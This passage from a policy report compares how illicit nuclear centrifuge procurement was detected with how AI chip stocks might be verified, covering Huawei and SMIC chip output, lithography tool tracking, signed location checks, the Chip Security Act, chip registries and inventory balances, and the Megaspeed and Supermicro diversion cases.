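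The gap between two years and ten arises partly because the two sides measure to different endpoints. Kemp measures to the point when engineers have a design ready for a plant, and Albright's group to the point when the plant can make enough uranium for a weapon. But this difference doesn't explain the whole gap. Kemp calls Australia's six years the slowest development on record, which is hard to reconcile with Sweden's ten years of failure.

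### Five national records

The two sides also use "foreign help" loosely. A programme can import knowledge, goods or both, but only the goods appear in customs records. The table lists knowledge and goods separately, using the histories from Albright and colleagues.

| Programme | Foreign knowledge | Foreign goods | Time to a first plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Captured German and Austrian engineers | None known | About 12 years to a pilot plant, almost 15 to weapon scale |
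| Brazil | German centrifuge experts | Yes | About 9 years to some 50 poor machines, several more to 1,000 |
| Iraq | Designs and three or four German specialists | Yes | Unfinished, but on course for 7 to 10 years |
| Pakistan | Stolen European designs and experienced engineers | Yes | About 10 years |
| Iran | Designs and aid from the Khan network | Yes | More than 15 years |

Only the Soviet centrifuge programme fits the idea of a programme that had no need to buy anything. It took 15 years, but that is a poor guide to how long a developing country would take today, because the Soviet Union was a great industrial power and its engineers had to invent the modern centrifuge.

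The other four programmes all bought abroad, but they may have done so only because it was easier. Iraq provides better evidence that a programme can need imports. In 1987 and 1988 its engineers tried to make parts at home for an earlier type of centrifuge. According to exportcontrols.info's *Background on Al Furat as Envisioned by Iraq in the 1980s*, poor machine tools, weak quality control and inexperience kept them from making the parts accurately enough. They concluded that they could not build the newer type without extensive foreign help.

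Kemp would partly accept this. In the MIT interview, he says that Libya, and possibly Iraq, were held back by their own institutions, and that technology controls can make these weaknesses worse. Jenkins adds that Kemp still sees some value in controls, because they force states to solve problems themselves and can keep high-performance centrifuges out of reach.

Foreign help did not guarantee success either. All six cascades in Pakistan's first plant failed within six months of starting. Iran turned down part of what the Khan network offered in 1987, and Albright and colleagues think this contributed a good deal to Iran's delays.

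For developing countries, the record up to 2013 supports Albright's group, but on industrialised states the two sides are closer than their language suggests. Albright's group expected countries such as South Korea and Turkey to be able to make most of a centrifuge themselves, and to import certain items mainly to save time and money. A government that badly wanted secrecy could decide to accept the extra time and expense of making those items itself.

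Programmes that buy little from abroad can stay hidden for decades. Kemp says that American intelligence did not officially conclude that the Soviet Union had centrifuges until 34 years after its first plant, and missed China's programme for roughly 21 years. Both countries were large and closed, which also helped to hide their programmes. Still, domestic production could account for many of the worst failures of detection even if it is rare.

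### Watching the machines that make rotors

When a state starts making rotors instead of buying them, investigators have to look for the machines and materials used to make them. Iraq made this change deliberately, planning to buy parts for 50 centrifuges in Europe, along with equipment to make more at home and enough materials for a few thousand centrifuges, according to exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports*.

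The Iraqis argued over when to buy the machines. They had no tested prototype, so a change of design could make expensive machines useless. But if they waited, Western intelligence agencies would have longer to discover the programme and obstruct the purchases. In late 1988 the Iraqis decided to buy the machines before they had a tested prototype.

Iraq's Al Furat project was meant to make 1,000 centrifuges a year and later 4,000, with a generous allowance for rejects. By mid-1989 Iraq had signed most of the important contracts for flow-forming machines, furnaces, welding equipment and computer-controlled machine tools. It also ordered clean rooms from a British company and a German one, Interatom. Iraq told Interatom that the building it was working on was a workshop for making tubes, and kept the centrifuge specialists away from Interatom's staff.

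These orders gave outsiders an early chance to notice the programme. The clean rooms were due in late 1990 and were already behind schedule, so the factory could not have run as planned until at least about two years after the first big contracts.

But it is easier to give an innocent explanation for a machine than for a rotor. exportcontrols.info's *H+H Metalform* describes a small German maker of flow-forming machines that supplied Iraq's missile and centrifuge programmes. In October 1987 the company applied to export a machine that Iraq wanted for missile parts, and said it would make parts for milk and oil separators. The German export office replied that no licence was necessary. The office had fewer than 100 employees to handle about 100,000 applications a year, and none of the employees knew anything about missiles.

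Iraq really was using such machines for missiles, so an investigator who saw through the milk-separator story would have learned about the missile work and might have stopped there, without discovering the centrifuge programme. Brazil's navy bought H+H's first machine in 1984. It probably went to Brazil's centrifuge programme, although other Brazilian customers used theirs for rockets.

The seller of a machine can know more than the licensing office. Iraq had to give H+H drawings of the parts it wanted to make, and a German court later decided that the owners must have understood the military purpose from those drawings. H+H also had to keep helping after delivery. A leader of the missile programme once telephoned to say a machine was broken, when the technicians had actually failed to adjust it for a slightly different metal. Service calls and experts' visits to a customer's workshop can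 therefore be useful evidence long after the sale.

Sadly, H+H had little reason to report any of this. Iraq secretly owned half the company.

### What Huawei and SMIC can make

China is the main country that could build a large covert cluster from its own chips. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series, and relies mainly on the Shanghai company SMIC to manufacture the processors.

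SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts production at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. But Epoch AI rates even the newest model, the Ascend 950, at about half an H100, and expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. The rating is uncertain. ChinaTalk rated the older Ascend 910C higher, at 0.77 of an H100, probably because that model combines two processors in one package.

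Forecasts differ more than the estimates for this year:

- Epoch AI thinks Huawei's share could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's output by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.
- Futurum's *Escape Velocity*, by a consultancy, expects Chinese AI processors to catch up in 2027 or 2028. It points out that Huawei's revenue from them rose from $340 million to $4.73 billion a quarter between late 2023 and late 2025.
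- A Morgan Stanley analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) thinks the effective gap is narrowing, because Huawei can make up for weaker chips by packaging and connecting them better.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. Revenue can grow fourteenfold while market share falls, if the leader is also growing quickly, and better connections improve a cluster without adding chips. Epoch AI's forecast is the most useful for measuring total capacity because it counts computing output. Huawei recently raised the price of one version of the Ascend 950 by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, which also suggests that supply is tight.

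In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire uses the gap between Huawei and Nvidia to argue for keeping US export controls. For detecting a covert cluster, though, the relevant figure is the number of chips Huawei makes, not its output relative to Nvidia's. If the industry adds about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia supplies two-thirds of them, the upper limit for Huawei, 4% of Nvidia's output, is nearly 900,000. That is about 30 times the example cluster of 29,000 H100s, and more than the central estimate for all the chips smuggled to China through 2025. Huawei's output could also fall from 4% to 1% of Nvidia's without any cut in Huawei's production, if Nvidia doubled its own output twice.

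Chinese customers are already building sites of this size. The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, or about 80,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's rating. Huawei's own data centre in the same region has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). DeepSeek's planned site and Huawei's each represent nearly three times the capacity of the example cluster, and neither needs a shipment of Nvidia chips.

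Chinese chips do make a site easier to find in another way, because they use more power for the same amount of computing. The Horinger centre's computing equipment draws about 170 megawatts. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, nearly twice the figure for OpenAI's computing. With such chips, the example cluster would need about 60 megawatts instead of 32.

Developers may also dislike using Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei chips delayed the training of one DeepSeek model. A covert project would have to accept such delays or risk buying from smugglers.

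### The limits set by memory and lithography

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's production, according to Epoch AI. US controls have cut Chinese companies off from the latest memory from all three leading makers. The Ascend 950 is the first Huawei AI chip to use memory that Huawei designed itself, but the company has published few details about how much of this memory it can make. Futurum expects Chinese memory to reach the newest generation in 2028. Mass-producing that memory is harder than developing it, so Epoch AI could still be right about a shortage after 2028.

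The other main limit is lithography. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, because the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. SMIC uses the previous generation, immersion lithography, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres instead of 13.5. That wavelength is too long to print the finest patterns in one pass, so the factory splits each pattern into parts and prints them one after another. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, which raises costs and ruins more chips.

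Immersion lithography still works well enough to make AI chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way, and Nvidia's A100 came from the same kind of production line. SMIC's best processes are in the same range or slightly better. Export controls on EUV machines have therefore made Chinese AI chips scarcer and more expensive, but have not stopped production.

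A covert project would need very little of that production. About 38,000 Ascend 910Cs would match the example cluster. Each contains two processors of roughly 665 square millimetres, and a standard silicon wafer holds about 80 processors of that size. If only 30% of them worked, the factory would have to process about 3,200 wafers. A production line that finished 20,000 wafers a month could do that in five days.

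Memory would not be a serious obstacle either. At eight stacks per chip, the cluster would need about 300,000 stacks, or 4% of the 7 million that Samsung shipped to Chinese customers in December 2024. Huawei and others have presumably used many of those, but a government could have set aside a few per cent without anyone abroad noticing.

### Lithography machines as a target

An agreement could also track the tools. EUV machines are probably the easiest high-technology product to count. ASML sold 44 in 2024 for about €8.3 billion, or nearly €190 million each, and had delivered only about 300 in total by the end of that year. By comparison, H+H's first contract with Iraq covered nine flow-forming machines and accessories for 27 million marks, or about €1.5 million per machine.

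Buyers cannot easily hide an EUV machine or run it without ASML's help. The largest type arrives in about 250 crates, and some 250 engineers need around six months to assemble it. Afterwards ASML's staff maintain it and supply parts that wear out, such as the mirror that collects light. Without these parts, the machine would soon become less reliable, and moving it to another factory would require specialists to take it apart and realign it. ASML therefore knows where its EUV machines are, so a verifier with ASML's records could start with a nearly complete list.

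The list would be much less useful for finding secret AI chip production. A party could use a declared machine for undeclared chips, and a factory can also make AI chips without EUV. Verifiers would have to include immersion machines, which are harder to track because both ASML and the Japanese company Nikon make them, many more of them exist than EUV machines, and factories use them for chips in phones, cars and household goods. The machines also last a long time. ASML has said that about 95% of the lithography machines it sold over the previous three decades are still in use.

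Besides lithography machines, a chip factory uses machines that deposit thin layers of material, etch them away, or inspect the results. A large factory has hundreds of these. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan dominate much of this market, although Chinese companies such as Naura and AMEC now supply many of the deposition and etching tools.

Withdrawing maintenance support does not reliably close a chip factory. After the United States tightened its rules in October 2022, American toolmakers pulled their engineers out of the Chinese memory company YMTC. YMTC kept operating and later sold more advanced memory. It already had the tools, and its own staff and Chinese suppliers could take over part of the maintenance.

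### China's lawful purchases

A secret factory's order would be a tiny part of China's tool purchases, most of which are legal. The industry association SEMI put these purchases at nearly $50 billion in 2024, about 42% of the world total. In the first half of that year, China accounted for almost half of ASML's machine sales, as Chinese factories hurried to take delivery before rules became stricter.

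Controls are meant to separate advanced factories from ordinary ones, but both use much of the same equipment. A company can buy immersion lithography machines for a plant that makes car chips and later use some of them to make AI processors. This is harder than switching software on an AI chip, because engineers have to develop the new process and may need other tools, but the company can do it without ordering more lithography machines from abroad.

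The suppliers' governments also have different rules. A US House committee reported in October 2025 that the five leading toolmakers had sold $38 billion of equipment to Chinese customers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. It found that Dutch and Japanese companies could sell Chinese buyers some tools that American companies could not. Five suppliers are few enough to monitor, but this helps less if their governments disagree about which sales to stop.

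Customs data can leave a tool's origin unclear. China imports many tools from Singapore, where Applied Materials has large factories, and Malaysia, where Lam Research has one. A shipment from either country may therefore be an American company's lawful delivery from its own plant. Because chip smugglers also use both countries, an investigator needs the tool's maker, model and serial number to distinguish a lawful delivery from a diversion, and ordinary trade statistics do not include them.

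China is also trying to end its reliance on imported tools. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-backed project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML equipment. The machine could produce EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. If the project succeeds, foreign investigators will have to look for special mirrors and lasers instead of complete machines, much as they had to look for flow-forming machines once Iraq decided to make its own rotors.

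### How tools compare with flow-forming machines and chips

Chipmaking tools combine very good traceability with weak evidence of purpose.

| Property | Flow-forming machines | Chipmaking tools | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Fairly low, since missile and aircraft makers use them too | Low for AI, even with EUV, which makes many kinds of advanced chip | High for AI work, low for forbidden AI work |
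| Volume | A few machines | Hundreds for a large factory, including dozens for lithography | Thousands or tens of thousands |
| Supplier concentration | A few specialist firms | One company for EUV, two for immersion, a handful for most other steps | A few designers and mostly one manufacturer |
| Civil demand | Small | More than $100 billion a year | Several times larger than for tools |
| Traceability | Moderate, since a lorry can move one | Very good for EUV, weaker for older and smaller tools | Weak after resale |

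In one respect, an order for a flow-forming machine is better evidence than an order for a lithography machine, because few organisations in a developing country have any use for flow forming. Even an ambiguous order therefore justifies questioning the buyer, whereas an order for a lithography machine from an established Chinese chipmaker is routine.

The biggest advantage of tracking tools is early warning. TSMC started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. The owner of a new factory has to order machines months or years ahead, install them, and learn to make chips without too many defects. Even after that, a wafer spends around three months in the factory before packaging. An observer who notices the tool orders may therefore have two or three years before the factory can supply a covert cluster, while one who notices a delivery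 of finished accelerators may have only weeks.

Equipment orders give warning only of new capacity. SMIC already has the machines, trained staff and a working process, so it could make another 38,000 Ascend chips without first placing an order that would reveal its plans. Investigators learned of SMIC's progress mostly by examining its products. In 2023 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and found a 7-nanometre SMIC processor. A secret AI project would not put its chips on sale, so verifiers would need some way to check what existing factories were producing.

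## Tracing centrifuge parts and chips after sale

A supplier's records normally list only the first buyer, and smugglers often pass goods through several more. To trace a pump or a chip past the first buyer, an investigator needs something on or inside the item that links it to those records. Investigators usually need to have centrifuge goods in hand to make that link. An AI chip can in principle identify itself over a network, and the delay in its reply puts an upper limit on its distance from the computer that contacted it.

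### How investigators trace centrifuge goods

High-grade steel leaves the mill with a certificate listing its composition, test results and batch number. The mill also marks the batch number on the metal. A dealer may then cut a bar into pieces and sell them to several customers, and a workshop that machines a piece into a rotor part cuts away the marked surface. Aerospace companies copy the number onto each piece because they have to know where every part came from, but a secret programme has no such duty.

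A laboratory can still analyse a finished part and compare the result with mill records. The comparison may identify the mill, but a mill makes many nearly identical batches, and the certificate for each batch can be traced only to the first customer.

Pumps, pressure gauges and frequency converters are easier to trace, since each unit has a serial number and the manufacturer usually keeps a record of where it went. UN investigators used such records to trace British-made pressure transmitters from a rocket that North Korea launched in December 2012 to a trading company in Taiwan. They could do this only because the rocket had fallen into the sea and South Korea's navy had recovered parts of it. Investigators can't examine the equipment in a hidden centrifuge plant, and its owner can remove the nameplates.

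Used centrifuge parts sometimes carry uranium particles that are better evidence of their history than any label. In 2003 IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces at Natanz and found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said it had never made such uranium and that the particles had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad. Pakistan later gave the agency some of its own centrifuge parts for comparison, and the results largely supported Iran's account. AI chips carry no similar evidence, because nothing on a chip shows what it has computed once its memory is clear.

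### Serial numbers and secret keys

Servers and the boards inside them have printed serial numbers, and an AI chip also stores an electronic one that software can read. Both are useful for stocktaking if the owner is honest, but a dishonest owner can replace a label or alter the software to report another chip's number.

A secret key is much harder to copy. The factory stores a long random number, the private key, inside the chip and records a matching public key. The chip can sign any message with its private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot practically work out the private key. Nvidia's chips have held such keys since the H100 generation, originally so cloud customers could confirm that their data was on genuine hardware.

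Scher and Thiergart regard each chip's private key as the main security problem for location checks, because anyone who extracted it could make another computer pass for the chip. The damage would depend on how the keys were obtained. A laboratory that needed a week per chip would take centuries to extract the keys for a cluster of 29,000 chips, but a software flaw that exposed the key of every chip of one model would defeat the whole system. So would the theft of the manufacturer's key, which certifies that the chips are genuine.

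### How a location check works

A location check combines the signature with a timer:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts the timer.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the chip's public key. Because the number is new each time, an old reply is useless.
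4. The server converts the delay into the greatest possible distance to the chip.

The conversion is:

greatest distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. In 10 milliseconds a signal can cover 2,000 kilometres, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,000 kilometres away.

Radio and laser signals travel faster through the air, at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second. An owner who used such a link could make a chip seem up to a third closer than it was, so a cautious verifier would assume the higher speed. The table ignores processing time.

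| Round-trip time | Greatest distance at fibre speed | Greatest distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km | 6,000 km |

Cable detours, network equipment and the chip's owner can all delay a reply, so a slow one proves little. But the owner cannot make a signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is not in Shanghai. A server in Hanoi would be less useful for ruling out China, because the border is less than 150 kilometres away and the reply would have to arrive within about 1 millisecond.

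Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A distance of 20 miles adds only a third of a millisecond to a signal's round trip through fibre. Accuracy of 20 miles would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from another nearby. The chip's location also would not show who was using it, because the user might be renting it from another country.

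### Assumptions behind the check

The check depends on a server that is fairly close to the chip and that both sides trust. For chips deep inside a large country, the server would probably have to be in that country too, where the host government could interfere with it. The verifier also has to know how long the chip takes to sign. Subtracting one millisecond too much would shrink the calculated distance by 100 kilometres.

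More seriously, the chip has to be switched on and connected to a network. The owner of a covert cluster could keep its chips offline, and the verifier would get no reply. Chips typically last only three to six years, so a missing reply could also mean that the chip had failed. To rule out that explanation, owners would have to hand over dead chips or let inspectors watch them being destroyed.

Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a signed permit. This would strongly discourage owners from keeping chips offline, but few governments would want a foreign supplier to be able to switch off their data centres. China has already questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20.

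Nobody has publicly shown that a commercial AI chip can protect its key from a government that has the chip in its own laboratory. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, but Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says the company privately told him it could do what Congress was proposing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster adds that Nvidia never put this in writing.

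Both could be partly right. Timing a signed reply is a fairly simple engineering task, and Nvidia already sells chips that can sign. An international agreement would need the system to be reliable against a hostile state, which is much harder to achieve.

### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia introduced a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. It uses server operating data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The software is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

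Starting with these companies makes sense because large smuggling cases have often involved little-known buyers in Southeast Asia. But Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not announce a start date, list the chips covered, or explain what would happen to a company that refused. Signed reports work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the H100 or H200.

The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 1% of the roughly 10 million AI chips Nvidia had sold by late 2025, and a smaller share of the total it has sold to date.

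Fleet Intelligence is also designed for American export controls. It helps customers prove the identity and location of their chips to auditors from the US Commerce Department. China would be very unlikely to accept this as neutral verification, because an American company wrote the software and an American agency audits the results.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory for exported chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The department would choose the mechanism, which could be a location check or just a periodic audit at the buyer's site.

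In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner who knows when auditors are coming can prepare for them, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait. The objection to predictable audits is more serious, because the department could act before the deadline but would not have to make its audits random.

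In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one the measures needed to join the defence bill. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December, but the Chip Security Act was likely to become law.

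At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion.

Even if the act worked perfectly, it would cover only a minority of the world's AI computing. Most of the capacity is in the United States, and the act would not apply to chips that stay there or to Huawei's chips in China. An agreement that limited both countries would need a much broader system.

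### A registry of chips

The broader system would probably start with a registry, a list of every chip above an agreed performance level. Each entry would need the chip's identity, owner, site and status, and the date somebody last confirmed them. Owners would report sales, moves, repairs and scrapping, and the new owner would confirm each transfer.

Scher and Thiergart describe the basic method as locating chips at one point in time and then making sure they stay monitored. Inspectors could locate the chips by visiting data centres or watching chip factories, then monitor them with cameras or signed location checks. Cameras and visits need no new chip technology, but they require access to the sites.

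Existing trade records could fill in only a small part of the registry. C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth only about $13.4 million in total, partly because C4ADS could count only chips named in the available documents.

### The inventory balance

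With a registry in place, inspectors could check whether the numbers add up:

missing = opening stock + additions − recorded removals − counted closing stock

Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 4,000 and records that it scrapped 500. It should now have 13,500. If inspectors count 13,300, then 200 are missing.

The same sum for the whole world needs great precision, because a 1% error on the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is 200,000 H100-equivalents, or about seven clusters of 29,000 H100s. The table also shows the error for a stock of 50 million, the rough estimate for the end of 2026.

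| Error | Out of 20 million | Example clusters | Out of 50 million | Example clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | 6.9 | 500,000 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 0.7 | 50,000 | 1.7 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 0.07 | 5,000 | 0.17 |

Independent counting errors partly cancel out when counts are added together. If 1,000 sites each hold 20,000 chips, and the typical count is off by 1%, or 200 chips, in either direction, the typical error in the total is 200 times the square root of 1,000, or about 6,300. An owner who secretly removed 29 chips from every site would have a cluster of 29,000. The shortage at each site would be well within the typical counting error, but the total shortage would be more than four times the typical error in the total.

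This works only if the errors are unrelated. If every site forgot to record 1% of its scrapped chips, the errors would add up instead of cancelling out.

Inspectors can do better by checking individual chips. If they picked about 2,100 entries at random from a registry of 20 million and inspected each chip in person, they would have a 95% chance of picking at least one from a hidden cluster of 29,000. A missing chip would not prove diversion, since the registry entry may be a clerical mistake. If one entry in a thousand were wrong for innocent reasons, the sample would include about two such errors. The method also can't detect the diversion of chips that never entered the registry.

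### What nuclear accounting adds

The IAEA calculates the same balance for nuclear material and calls the difference "material unaccounted for". At plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas, the difference is rarely exactly zero, because weighing and sampling are inexact and some material sticks to the equipment.

By 1994 about 70 kilograms of plutonium had built up inside the equipment of a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai, almost nine times the 8 kilograms the IAEA treats as enough for one weapon. The operator eventually recovered most of it. A 1965 inventory at a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, showed an unexplained loss of nearly 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Some American officials suspected it had gone to Israel, but investigators never established whether it had been taken or lost during processing.

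Chips are in one way easier to account for than the powder in a nuclear fuel plant, because they are separate objects, like the fuel assemblies in a reactor, which inspectors count and identify by number. A careful count of chips could be exact, so any discrepancy would come from errors in the records, false declarations or missing chips. But chips change hands and are spread across thousands of places, while reactor fuel stays at a few hundred known sites.

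A registry is also hard to repair after an interruption. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, IAEA inspectors kept a running inventory of Iran's centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows. Iran stopped cooperating with this monitoring in February 2021 and had the agency's cameras removed in June 2022. The IAEA later reported that it had lost track of how many of these parts Iran had made and still held. Even a short gap would be serious for AI chips, because at the estimated sales rate for late 2026, one month without factory figures would leave about 3 million H100-equivalents unrecorded, enough for about 100 of the example clusters.

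The opening stock would be the least reliable figure. Companies sold millions of chips before any registry existed, and some have already disappeared through smuggling. If an owner left a cluster out of the first declaration, no shortage would appear later, because the owner's balance would never have included those chips. Inspectors would have to compare the declarations with the manufacturers' old sales records.

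### The gap at Megaspeed

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed shows what such a comparison can reveal. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs worth at least $4.6 billion, according to press reporting that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed-owned equipment equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. With no opening stock and no known removals, the balance is:

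0 + 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000 missing

A 37% difference is far too large to be explained by ordinary counting errors. Epoch AI estimates that the 50,000 chips would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, almost four times the example cluster.

That does not show that the chips went to China. Some could have been in warehouses or at sites that Nvidia had not catalogued, and Megaspeed could have sold some lawfully. Epoch AI treats the case as an unproven allegation, and its smuggling model allows for the possibility that none were diverted. C4ADS found that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, which is a reason to investigate but does not show where the chips are.

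Outsiders have only the totals. An investigator with a list of the 136,000 chip identities could make much more progress, because Nvidia could remove the ones it had seen and Megaspeed would have to account for each of the others.

### The Supermicro prosecution

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI servers to China. Freifeld (2026) reports in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that the alleged scheme began around 2024 and used a company in Southeast Asia as a front to hide the Chinese customers.

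Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also allege that most of the servers the front company ordered for the defendants went to China, so the true total could be much higher than $510 million.

Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Sun is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Steven Chang, a former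 manager of the company's Taiwan business, remains at large. Sun's plea does not prove the allegations against the other two, and neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

Prosecutors allege that the scheme got past both the paperwork checks and the inspections at the buyer's site. In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, but prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China. If each server held eight GPUs, as is common, that count covered almost 17,000 chips.

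Checking whether the buyer's buildings could hold and power the servers it bought might have exposed the problem sooner. Prosecutors allege that the front company could neither store nor use so many servers. OpenAI's computing needed 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2025. At that rate, running all the servers would have taken about 155 megawatts. A small company without access to that much power had no obvious reason to keep ordering more.

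Signed replies from individual chips would also have been much harder to fake than a visual count. But Epoch AI estimates that only about half of the diverted chips were B200s, the Blackwell model that Nvidia's tool can check this way. For most of the others, inspectors would still have had to rely on records and what they could see at the site.

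## How illicit purchases are found, and how many are missed

Even when investigators can trace a pump or a chip, they need a reason to look for it. In the nuclear trade, that reason has often come from manufacturers' sales staff, who see price requests before anything ships. For AI chips, it has mostly come later, from prosecutors, journalists and customs statistics.

### From the sales office to the export control office

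A single sales office rarely sees enough to be suspicious. The Pakistani pump enquiries of 2006 are a good example, because the buyer spread them over several offices of one manufacturer. Albright and colleagues reconstructed the sequence:

- On 14 October a trading company suspected of buying for Pakistan's nuclear programme asked sales agents in Germany, the Netherlands and France for the same vacuum pumps and repair kits. Five days later it sent the request to another European agent.
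- Also on 14 October, it asked the German office for a second, different set of pumps and kits.
- On 16 October a trading company in Dubai asked for that second set, both in Germany and in Singapore.
- On 1 November the first company asked the German office for the second set again.

That makes at least eight messages in under three weeks. The German office might have noticed the repetition on its own, but the Singapore office saw only one request from a Dubai trader.

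Albright and colleagues call this the "barrage approach". The buyer expects most suppliers to ignore the request, so it contacts as many as possible and hopes that one will agree. This works only if the offices don't share information about the enquiries they receive. The manufacturer had told its sales offices to forward suspicious enquiries to a single database at headquarters, so every extra message made the pattern clearer.

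The system depended on sales staff forwarding enquiries, so an enquiry that nobody found odd would never have reached headquarters. The manufacturer also saw only the enquiries it received and couldn't know whether a competitor had sold Pakistan the pumps. Both trading companies were still looking for suspected nuclear goods in 2007 and 2008.

### What governments add

A government can compare enquiries from many manufacturers and check the names against its own intelligence. This works well because, as Albright and colleagues found, a few very active trading companies send many of the illicit enquiries.

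Governments can also be slow. When Iran sought the valves in 2002 and 2003, officials took more than a year to accept the manufacturer's suspicions, although the enquiries had begun around the time that Iran's Natanz plant became public knowledge. In the meantime, Iran bought the valves elsewhere.

A watch list can shorten that delay, because officials no longer have to work out from scratch why an ordinary-looking valve matters. Albright's group published an example list for centrifuges with 15 entries, including two kinds of valve. Some entries are for the centrifuge itself, such as ring magnets and maraging steel. Others are for making its parts, such as flow-forming machines, or for the plant around it, such as pumps and gauges for corrosive gas.

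The plant equipment is on the list because a programme needs so much of it. Large orders for pumps and valves can show that a plant is running or under construction, even if the programme makes its own rotors. Governments have used such purchases to learn about the progress and plans of centrifuge programmes in Iran, Iraq, Pakistan, India and North Korea.

A watch list is also easier to change than a control list, because a government can add an item without negotiating with other countries. But watch lists are based on what earlier programmes bought, so a programme that had an unusual design or made the listed goods domestically would be harder to notice.

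### The IAEA's trade analysts

The IAEA normally learns about suspicious purchases only if a government or company tells it. Besides declaring their nuclear material, many states have accepted an "additional protocol", which requires them to report some manufacturing and exports of sensitive equipment. *Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen, 2009) points out that these reports have gaps, because a government may not know what passes through its free-trade zones, and one with a secret programme will not declare it.

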